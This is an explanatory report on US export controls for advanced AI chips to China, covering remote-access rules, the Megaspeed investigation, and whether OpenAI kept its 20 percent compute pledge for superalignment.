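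The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, which makes it a poor chip for training. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed matters more for some kinds of inference. To generate one token, a chip has to read every active parameter from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. At 4,000 GB/s, the H20 reads the parameters in 17.5 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes only half a millisecond. The H100's memory runs at 3,350 GB/s, so the same read takes 21 milliseconds. For a single user, the H20 therefore generates tokens about 20 percent faster.

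The H20 loses this advantage when a company serves many users at once. The chip can then read each parameter once and use it for every request, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In this simplified example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous requests. Still, TPP was a poor measure of the H20's value for running large models, including reasoning models.

In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would also need a licence for the H20. In July, the government reversed its position and said it would grant licences.

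### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

On 15 January 2026, BIS went further and opened a route for chips much faster than the H20. It now judges some applications for exports to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them (Federal Register, 2026). An eligible chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

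BIS names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the TPP ceiling, much as the Itanium server was just under the 2002 limit. The memory ceiling is new and covers part of what the 2023 rule missed.

A chip below both ceilings still needs a licence, and the exporter must certify that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users;
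- the buyer is not a military user and will not give one remote access;
- the buyer has adequate physical security and checks its own customers; and
- exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of American sales.

BIS's summary describes the cap as a share of the product shipped to customers in the United States. The regulation compares aggregate TPP, counting American sales from the chip's launch until the date of the application. The two methods give the same answer for a single model but would differ if an exporter could pool several. Suppose American customers had bought 100,000 chips with a TPP of 5,000 and 100,000 with a TPP of 20,000. A 50 percent cap on units would allow 100,000 of the faster chips to go to China, and their combined TPP would equal 80 percent of the American total. A 50 percent cap on TPP would allow 62,500 of the faster chips.

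The cap removes the incentive to design chips specifically for China. A new version of the A800 or H20 made only for Chinese buyers would have no American sales, so its quota would be zero. It would also fail the requirement to have been on sale in the United States. Neither of the earlier rules had a similar feature.

The cap only loosely limits Chinese computing, though, because it grows with American sales and applies separately to each chip model. If American customers had bought 400,000 H200s (an invented figure), up to 200,000 could go to China. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. BIS can refuse a licence even when exports are below the cap, so the real limit depends on how officials use their discretion.

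An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment there before export. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It checks the chip's TPP, memory speed, connection speed and memory capacity against the licence application, and may test a representative sample if it chooses the sample itself. This should catch a chip that is faster than its maker claims. Because testing cannot show who will use the chip, BIS relies on the buyer's own checks and on a list of intended remote users from China and several other countries.

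BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year. The change does not seem to have reopened the Chinese market quickly. HotHardware reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's revenue forecast for the following quarter assumed no data-centre sales to China. The forecast does not show what Nvidia had already shipped, and small deliveries may have taken place earlier.

### Misdescribed designs at the foundry

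These rules assume that officials know a chip's rating. Nvidia publishes its specifications, but a less well-known designer can lie about them to the foundry, the company that manufactures chips from other firms' designs. According to BIS's January 2025 rule, the foundry may not notice because contracts can forbid it to analyse a customer's design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. A customer may also order a modest-looking die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) and have another company combine several dies into one powerful package.

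In 2023, BIS told foundries to investigate any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that most AI chips use. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, so a dishonest customer could avoid investigation by staying below 50 billion.

BIS wrote that the risk was "not hypothetical". In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry, even though American rules barred Huawei from using advanced foundries. Press reports traced the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo to its Entity List of companies subject to special licence requirements, and it issued new rules for foundries at about the same time.

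The rules reversed the burden of proof. BIS now presumes that any logic chip made with roughly 16-nanometre or more advanced technology is a controlled data-centre chip when a foundry or packaging company exports it. There were three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on a list of approved companies, which began with 33 names including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, or is an authorised designer from Taiwan or another trusted country whose details the foundry reports to BIS.
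- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a second approved list, which began with 24 names, makes the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS had evidently learned from the earlier MTOPS limits that a fixed threshold eventually covers ordinary products.

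The foundry can estimate the transistor count without relying on the customer by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. If that number is 100 million, a die reaches the 30 billion limit at 300 square millimetres. The limit applies to the total across all the dies in a package, so two dies of 200 square millimetres count as 40 billion transistors even though each has only 20 billion.

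Transistor count is a cruder guide to AI performance than TPP, so a Chinese company designing a large processor for cars could face the presumption even if its chip's TPP were well below 4,800. Transistor count is still more useful here because the foundry can check it, whereas only the customer knows the chip's TPP.

BIS tightened the system in November 2026 with an interim rule that also dealt with rented computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised. Under the 2025 rule, the second and third routes depended on who packaged the chip and how many transistors it had. They now also depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A shell company in a third country should therefore gain less from finding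 a respectable packager, provided the foundry can establish who owns the shell company.

### Are compliant chips a loophole?

Nvidia argues that a chip below the published limit is a lawful product, whatever the reason for its design. It also argues that Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will write their software for Huawei's and will be hard to win back. Computer makers made a similar argument when export limits were set in MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson summarise their argument as being that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead, and that lost sales finance foreign rivals.

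Nvidia sold the A800, H800 and H20 openly under specifications that BIS could read, so the sales were legal avoidance rather than evasion. Exporters need a definite limit to know what they may sell, but companies can then design products to fall just below it. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if companies redesigned chips to get around the limits, she would control those chips the next day. A government can do that, but then companies cannot rely on the published limits.

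Nvidia's commercial case against the controls is harder to judge. In 2004, China bought only 3 percent of America's exports of computers and components, so the older controls put little revenue at risk. Nvidia has had more at stake, since China provided about 13 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2025. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* supports part of Nvidia's case, finding that restrictions have accelerated Chinese investment in domestic chips and may erode American firms' market share. But China already had strong reasons to build its own chip industry, and buying H20s would not have stopped it from doing so.

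Critics reply that the limits measured the wrong things. The 2022 rule restricted only chips with both fast arithmetic and fast connections, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept full arithmetic speed. The 2023 rule was based mainly on arithmetic speed, so Nvidia reduced that and kept fast memory. Customers valued the capability that Nvidia kept in each case. DeepSeek's training speed and the H20's memory indicate that the criticism is correct. It supports better limits, but it does not show that Nvidia broke the existing ones.

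Asia Society discusses the option of a sliding scale, under which the limit would rise as the best chips improve. This would spare BIS from rewriting its rules after every new product and let American companies keep selling older models. The test that Goodman and colleagues devised suggests that the scale should follow what Chinese buyers can obtain elsewhere and what the chips enable them to do, rather than stay a generation behind Nvidia's latest product. MTOPS limits had to rise because personal computers could not be controlled, but only a few companies design leading AI chips and fewer still can manufacture them. BIS could therefore have kept the old limit in 2026, and raising it to a TPP of 21,000 was a choice about trade and technological leadership.

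## Country quotas, offshore data centres and rented computing

Until November 2026, a data-centre company in Malaysia or Singapore could in practice buy American chips that Nvidia could not sell to China and rent time on them to Chinese customers. To prevent this, the US government published a worldwide quota system in January 2025, but never enforced it. In November 2026 it began requiring a licence for chips in foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

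### The AI Diffusion Rule

The quotas came from BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which appeared five days before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, and another to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. BIS then varied the chip requirement by destination:

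- Companies in a group of allied and partner countries could receive chips without an individual licence.
- Macau and 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, could not use the new exemptions.
- Every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*. Its government could double the quota by making certain commitments to the United States.

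Data-centre operators that accepted BIS's security conditions had a separate route with larger allowances. BIS divided these operators into "universal" and "national" validated end users, according to National Law Review.

The country quota still allowed a large training run. 50,000 H100s in one cluster, running at 40 percent utilisation, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two months. But BIS expected that by the end of the decade leading developers would build clusters many times larger than any existing one, and it wanted those clusters in countries with a low risk of diversion.

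BIS also exempted small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per customer per year. The notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, describes such quantities as well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. That was fair for the largest American training runs, but 1,700 H100s could have repeated DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours of training in about ten weeks.

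The exemption gave a large buyer a reason to split itself into several customers. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, the limit applied to "any individual ultimate consignee", meaning the final recipient. Unless BIS treated companies under common ownership as one recipient, a group with ten subsidiaries could have ordered 269 million TPP in a year, or about 17,000 H100s, and a group with thirty could have ordered more than a whole country's quota. Refrigerant-gas quotas attracted new companies for much the same reason.

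BIS had taken some precautions. The exemption did not cover sales through distributors, so the exporter would know each recipient's name. It also did not cover transfers within a country, so the ten subsidiaries could not have used it to move their chips into one building, though they might still have connected their machines over a network. A recipient had to notify BIS only on reaching the annual limit, so one that stopped at 26 million TPP would not have had to report anything. How well these precautions would have worked is unknown, because BIS dropped the rule before exporters had to comply with it.

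### The case for quotas and the decision not to enforce them

BIS argued that the rule had to apply worldwide because chips could be stolen or diverted from any country, even an ally with good export controls. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without restrictions. BIS also accepted that the world could not get the full benefit of AI unless trusted foreign companies had large quantities of chips, and that American developers might need clusters abroad. It tried to reconcile these needs with the risk of theft and diversion through quotas and exemptions.

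Nvidia and American allies objected. According to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*, American officials wanted other countries to build their AI systems on American hardware before China could offer a good alternative. A quota on a friendly country works against that goal, and it applies whether or not anyone there has diverted a chip. But if BIS restricts only the countries where it suspects diversion, smugglers can move to another country.

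On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The agency's head, Jeffery Kessler, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" in the announcement. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) notes that BIS promised a replacement and, the same day, issued new guidance that could itself create licence requirements.

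Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several possible replacements, including a stricter worldwide system without country groups, an end to the exemption for small orders, deals with individual governments, and controls aimed at smuggling hotspots in Southeast Asia. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran the data centres and the connected cloud services. By July, the Commerce Department had drafted controls on Malaysia and Thailand, the Bangkok Post reported. BIS took another sixteen months to issue a rule, which used parts of both ideas.

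### Renting chips that a company could not buy

Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world for an entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. A Chinese company therefore needs a licence to buy H100s through a Malaysian subsidiary. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied after the Diffusion Rule ended, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

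A Malaysian company without a Chinese parent could buy the same chips, install them in Malaysia and sell computing time over the internet. A Chinese customer would upload its data and code, run the training and download the finished weights without owning any chips or bringing them into China.

In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a panel discussion from January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel attributed much of the new capacity to ByteDance and other Chinese companies but gave no breakdown.

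The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh reports these figures, citing Nikkei Asia, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. They are rough because cloud companies and their customers do not routinely publish remote-access contracts, and the 2027 projection may not hold under the new rule.

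Renting computing power legally is also less risky than smuggling chips. National Law Review (2026) asks why anyone would divert chips when they could apparently sell the computing power to China within the law. But the customer depends on a provider that can cut off service, and a government can change the rules.

BIS had given exporters good reason to think that renting out computing capacity was legal. It had advised that a company providing such capacity was outside the export regulations because it sent the user no goods, software or technology. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023), when BIS issued the "for an entity" rule in October 2023, it asked the public how it should deal with rented computing. That request is some evidence that BIS did not think the new rule already covered the practice.

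By contrast, under the guidance of May 2025, access to computing could be a red flag that an exporter had to resolve, or could require a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Representative Michael Lawler, meanwhile, told Congress that existing controls did not cover remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A cloud company in Singapore could therefore find official support for either view. The House passed Lawler's bill to extend the controls to remote access, but it did not become law.

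### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, is the best-known case. American investigators suspect that some of its chips went to China.

The Commerce and Justice departments gave the official account of the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, Commerce began investigating in 2024 after its monitoring found signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over a criminal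 investigation. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang in the statement.

Most of the other details come from an October 2025 New York Times report, as summarised by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*. Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. In June 2024 Alice Huang attended a gathering of Nvidia's big Asian customers in Taipei. Within a year, the company had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. American officials who visited its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in September 2024 found some chips still in their boxes. They suspected the chips might be destined for China but had no firm proof.

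The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) puts Megaspeed's purchases at more than $4.8 billion over two years. At an assumed price of $40,000 for a chip and its share of the server, $2 billion would buy 50,000 chips, about as many as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country.

Later accounts go further than the 2025 evidence. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* says the October investigation claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of chips into China. The Taiwanese summary instead gives $2 billion as the value of everything Megaspeed bought, with the amount that may have gone to China unknown. Tom's Hardware also cites a newer New York Times report that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments, either from Nvidia or through third parties, for eight months after Nvidia's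 no-sell listing. If so, the ban on the parent company did little to control its subsidiary.

Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says it complies with American export controls. In 2025, Nvidia said it had found no evidence of smuggling and that Megaspeed had its headquarters in Singapore and no Chinese shareholders. It has since argued that the Commerce Department permitted its shipments.

The legal position depends on facts still in dispute. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal. Buying them for a Chinese company would have required a licence under the 2023 rule even if they stayed in Malaysia. If Megaspeed bought them on its own account and rented them to Chinese customers, the legal position depends on whether the rule covered rental. The unopened boxes are weak evidence of diversion, since a data centre still being fitted out will also have chips in boxes.

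The investigation became political in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, who is no relation. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would have required any exporter to get a licence to supply it, whereas Nvidia's no-sell list was a company policy.

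### Smuggled chips and prosecutions

The joint statement also says that prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the second Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. At the assumed price of $40,000 a chip, each billion dollars represents about 25,000 chips, so the charges could concern anything from about 50,000 chips to several times that number. This estimate is rough because chip prices vary widely and the departments gave no total.

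A Californian man charged recently faces up to 20 years in prison over more than $300 million of chips, or about 7,500 chips at $40,000 each. In Singapore, prosecutors have charged three men with fraud over the true destination of AI servers. A court may reject some of these accusations, but they still make it hard to accept Jensen Huang's 2025 statement that there was "no evidence" of diversion.

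The charges are an unreliable measure of total smuggling. They leave out undiscovered smuggling, and their number rises when the government assigns more investigators. Customs records don't show the total either, because the American export entry for a server sent to Malaysia is the same whether the server stays there or later goes to China. Malaysian and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether companies sent servers on to undeclared destinations. American officials have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, which would give direct evidence of diversion, but only for those shipments.

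### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released its replacement for the Diffusion Rule in mid-November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

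A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. A supplier counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS will decide applications case by case.

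The rule still applies after the sale. If a data centre starts with European customers and later rents the same chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the new rental as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. The duty falls on whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them.

Suppliers must also obtain information about the checks that a data centre makes on its users, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those users. National Law Review notes that if the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, suppliers would be safest not asking about a data centre's users.

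A Chinese company does not avoid the rules by using an intermediary. Suppose a Singapore start-up rents 2,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Beijing. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the start-up's computing counts if the supplier has reason to know about the arrangement, and the same applies if the start-up provides the finished model to a Chinese company. This covers companies that benefit from the computing as well as those that log in to use it, but a supplier several contracts away may struggle to find out who will receive a model.

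Data centres that already provide significant computing to the covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres shortly before the rule appeared, according to a Reuters report cited by The Tech Portal. Because existing providers also need a licence, signing a contract early does not by itself protect these companies.

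The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore install these chips in its Malaysian data centre without a country licence, but it still needs a licence under the 12 million TPP test if it rents too much of the capacity to Chinese customers.

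When a rule lists five countries, traders have an incentive to go through a sixth. BIS can add countries to the list, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, among other measures. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use. Those records could help officials more than a paper licence, because they could reveal discrepancies, such as a data centre that reports 10,000 GPUs but uses only enough electricity for 2,000.

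The rule formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, the exemption of 26.9 million TPP, the special status for approved data centres and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept two parts: an exemption for companies in the chip supply chain and the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

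### What 12 million TPP allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

and 758 H100s exceed the threshold. At 40 percent utilisation they could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just under the European threshold for systemic risk. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months. With newer chips the number is smaller. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips would be enough.

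The threshold is less than half the old exemption of 26.9 million TPP, but the two figures measure different things. The exemption limited how much a customer could receive in a year, so a company that used it fully for three years would own 80.7 million TPP. The new threshold limits how much computing power a data centre makes available at one time. It does not rise each year, but it doesn't limit how long customers can use the chips. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s for three years could perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP without crossing it.

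BIS adds up computing across "linked data centres", which are separate sites that share work and data over a network and operate as one. The link can be digital, so the sites don't have to be near each other or joined by a dedicated cable. The table shows how the rule applies to sites that each provide 7 million TPP, or about 442 H100s, to a Chinese customer.

| Arrangement | Total that BIS counts | Above 12 million TPP? |
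|---|---|---|
| Two linked sites with 7 million TPP each | 14 million | Yes |
| Two unlinked sites with 7 million TPP each | 7 million at each site | No |
| One site that provides 7 million TPP to each of two Chinese customers | 14 million | Yes |

The last row follows from WilmerHale's description of the threshold, which covers all access by companies from embargoed countries at a site. The rule therefore adds up the use of unrelated customers at one data centre, but not one customer's use of unrelated data centres. Ten small Chinese firms that each rent 100 H100s from the same operator together exceed the threshold. A large firm could rent 700 H100s from each of ten independent operators and stay below the threshold at every one. Its 7,000 chips could perform nearly 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

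A firm that splits its work in this way faces two obstacles. First, if it connected the sites to train a single model, BIS could argue that they had become linked. The firm could more safely use them for separate jobs, such as experiments, generating synthetic data or answering users' requests. Second, BIS now interprets the 2023 "for an entity" rule as covering a data centre's exclusive or primary remote user, meaning one with more than half of the site's computing power. On this reading, a site with 800 H100s could not provide 442 of them to one Chinese customer without a licence, but a site with 1,000 could.

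A fairer rule would also add up each customer's use across all operators. To apply it, BIS would need reports from the operators, since none of them can see what a customer rents elsewhere. The present rule already requires suppliers to obtain much of this information, but it doesn't require anyone to combine it by customer.

### Recommender systems, American sites and spin-offs

The 12 million TPP test does not apply if the data centre provides computing only for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and video apps use such systems to rank or suggest products and content. BIS requires that the system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations and that it not generate new content.

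The definition is strict, but compliance depends on how the customer uses chips that can also do many other jobs. A company could declare 5,000 H100s for video recommendations and train a language model on them overnight. That would breach the exemption, but the operator might not notice, because both jobs keep the chips busy and use a lot of electricity. The exemption also appears to have no size limit. BIS could reduce the temptation by capping the exempt computing power and requiring operators to keep records of the jobs that run on it.

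The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company can therefore rent more than 12 million TPP in Texas without triggering the rule, but not in Malaysia. The distinction makes some sense, because American investigators can more easily inspect a site in Texas and demand its records. But they still have to know which customers to investigate, and Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that would have made cloud companies report some of them.

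Spin-offs are harder to deal with. A Chinese group could separate its overseas business, move the headquarters to Singapore and sell most of the shares to foreign investors. The business would then have no Chinese headquarters or obvious Chinese parent. BIS anticipated such restructurings and told suppliers to also check for indirect ownership and control. Holland & Knight reads this as a broad view of who counts as an ultimate parent.

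But the instruction does not settle every case. Suppose three unrelated Chinese investors each own 20 percent of a Singapore company. Together they hold a majority, but none is its parent. A supplier that knew about the shareholdings would still have to guess whether it needed a licence. BIS has used a clearer test in its rule on affiliates of companies on the Entity List. That rule, which BIS (2025) suspended until 9 November 2026, adds up the stakes of all listed owners and applies once they reach 50 percent. A similar test here would cover the company in the example, though investors could still reduce their combined stake to 49 percent and keep control through contracts or loyal managers.

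Megaspeed shows how difficult these checks can be. It reportedly started as part of a Chinese company, while Nvidia said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Both statements could be true. A supplier that checked only the current share register would not learn who had financed the first orders or who had promised to use the chips.

### Whether BIS had the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. A company that rents out computing time sends the customer none of the restricted hardware. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. WilmerHale also points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, Lawler's bill, apparently because BIS thought it needed new powers.

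BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. It can argue that it is regulating the chips and only attaching a condition to their use. This argument is most convincing at the time of sale, when a supplier is asking to send a chip abroad and BIS can consider how the buyer will use it. It is less convincing for an operator that bought its chips lawfully in 2024 and now wants to accept a Chinese customer, because BIS has to call that a transfer even though the chips stay with the same company in the same building.

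The 90-day deadline has an even weaker legal basis, because the rule does not clearly identify which prohibition the operators would break by continuing without a licence. But an operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips may comply anyway, since BIS can restrict its future supplies.

BIS also claims that its 2023 rule "has never been limited" to chips going directly to Chinese companies. It says the words "for an entity" always covered exports on behalf of a Chinese company, including cases where that company was the main remote user. It has told companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

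The claim has some support in the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, where BIS had already described the 2023 controls as covering exports "on behalf of" companies based in embargoed countries. That wording fits a Chinese company that commissions a data centre in Malaysia, has a local firm buy the chips and takes all the computing power. It fits much less well when a cloud company buys chips for its general business and later finds that a Chinese customer uses 51 percent of them.

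BIS's past statements weaken any claim that its regulations already covered ordinary rental. The agency published advice that computing services fell outside the regulations, asked in 2023 how it should address them, and later supported a bill to cover them. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deployments "contestable". A company that relied on the old advice has a good defence, but to use it in an enforcement case, the company may first have to disclose contracts that BIS does not know about.

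## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and time quotas on research supercomputers

Organisations also ration computing internally. AI companies divide their chips among researchers, product teams and customers, and national laboratories divide time on their supercomputers among scientists. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a share of its compute to safety research, but gave outsiders no way to check whether it kept the promise. The US Department of Energy measures supercomputer time much more exactly, though its rules can still reward waste.

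### What OpenAI promised

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how to get AI systems that are much smarter than humans to follow human intentions. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

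The amount of compute promised depends heavily on how one reads the pledge. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI could use 100 units of compute in the first year and that this amount doubled every year. Over four years, it could use 1,500 units in total.

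| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of total compute each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same 20 units, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 | 1.3% |

The most generous reading gives 15 times as much compute as the least generous. The words "secured to date" rule out the first row, because they fix the denominator in July 2023. That matters a lot for a company growing as fast as OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier.

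"Secured" is also ambiguous, since it could mean only chips already running or also include chips that OpenAI had ordered or arranged to rent. If contracts for future supply had added another 100 units, the totals in the last three rows would double. Outside estimates can't settle this because they measure something else. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the compute that developers use rather than the compute they own.

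### What is known about delivery

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. About six people familiar with its work told Kahn it had never received close to 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023. Managers set its budget every quarter. The team could request extra GPUs between budgets, but the sources said managers routinely refused.

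All six were anonymous and said they feared losing their jobs or equity in the company. Five said access to compute worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the problem had existed from the start. Leike supported part of the account under his own name, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

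This is good evidence that the team was short of compute, but it does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Kahn's sources did not say how much compute the team received, so it may have had more or less than the 5 percent a year that an even schedule would provide. OpenAI had also written that it expected "many teams to contribute", so compute used elsewhere in the company could count toward the pledge. On the loosest reading, OpenAI could still comply by providing most of the compute in the final year, which ends in July 2027.

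In a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), five senators asked whether OpenAI would dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research, what steps it was taking to do so and, if it did not plan to, what the actual percentage was. They left out the pledge's words "secured to date", and so described the much larger pledge in the first row of the table.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent of compute to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He wrote that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team's. He did not say in that passage how much compute OpenAI had used for it.

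The announcement did mention other teams, as Kwon said. But in 2023 OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If any safety work counts, OpenAI can fill part of the quota with work it was already doing.

To check the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had in July 2023, how much each project had used since, and which projects counted toward it. OpenAI does not appear to have published any of this or appointed an auditor. Employees knew some of it, but those who left risked losing their equity unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. Kwon promised in his reply that OpenAI would not enforce such agreements.

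### What counts as safety research

A company can meet a safety quota that doesn't define safety by relabelling its work. Suppose it spends 3 percent of its compute on research into aligning future systems, 8 percent on training its products to refuse dangerous requests, and 9 percent on monitoring. It could truthfully report a safety share of 3 percent or 20 percent.

Monitoring can make up a large part of the higher figure. OpenAI said in August 2026 that a new monitoring system added about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covered (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A company that monitored half of its work at that rate would use about 9 percent of its total compute on the monitors. That might be the right choice, but the compute would go to ongoing operations and would not be available to safety researchers for new experiments.

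Some work counts as both safety and capabilities research. The Superalignment team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and a system that good at research could probably also help design more powerful models. Erben and colleagues noticed the same overlap in safety training.

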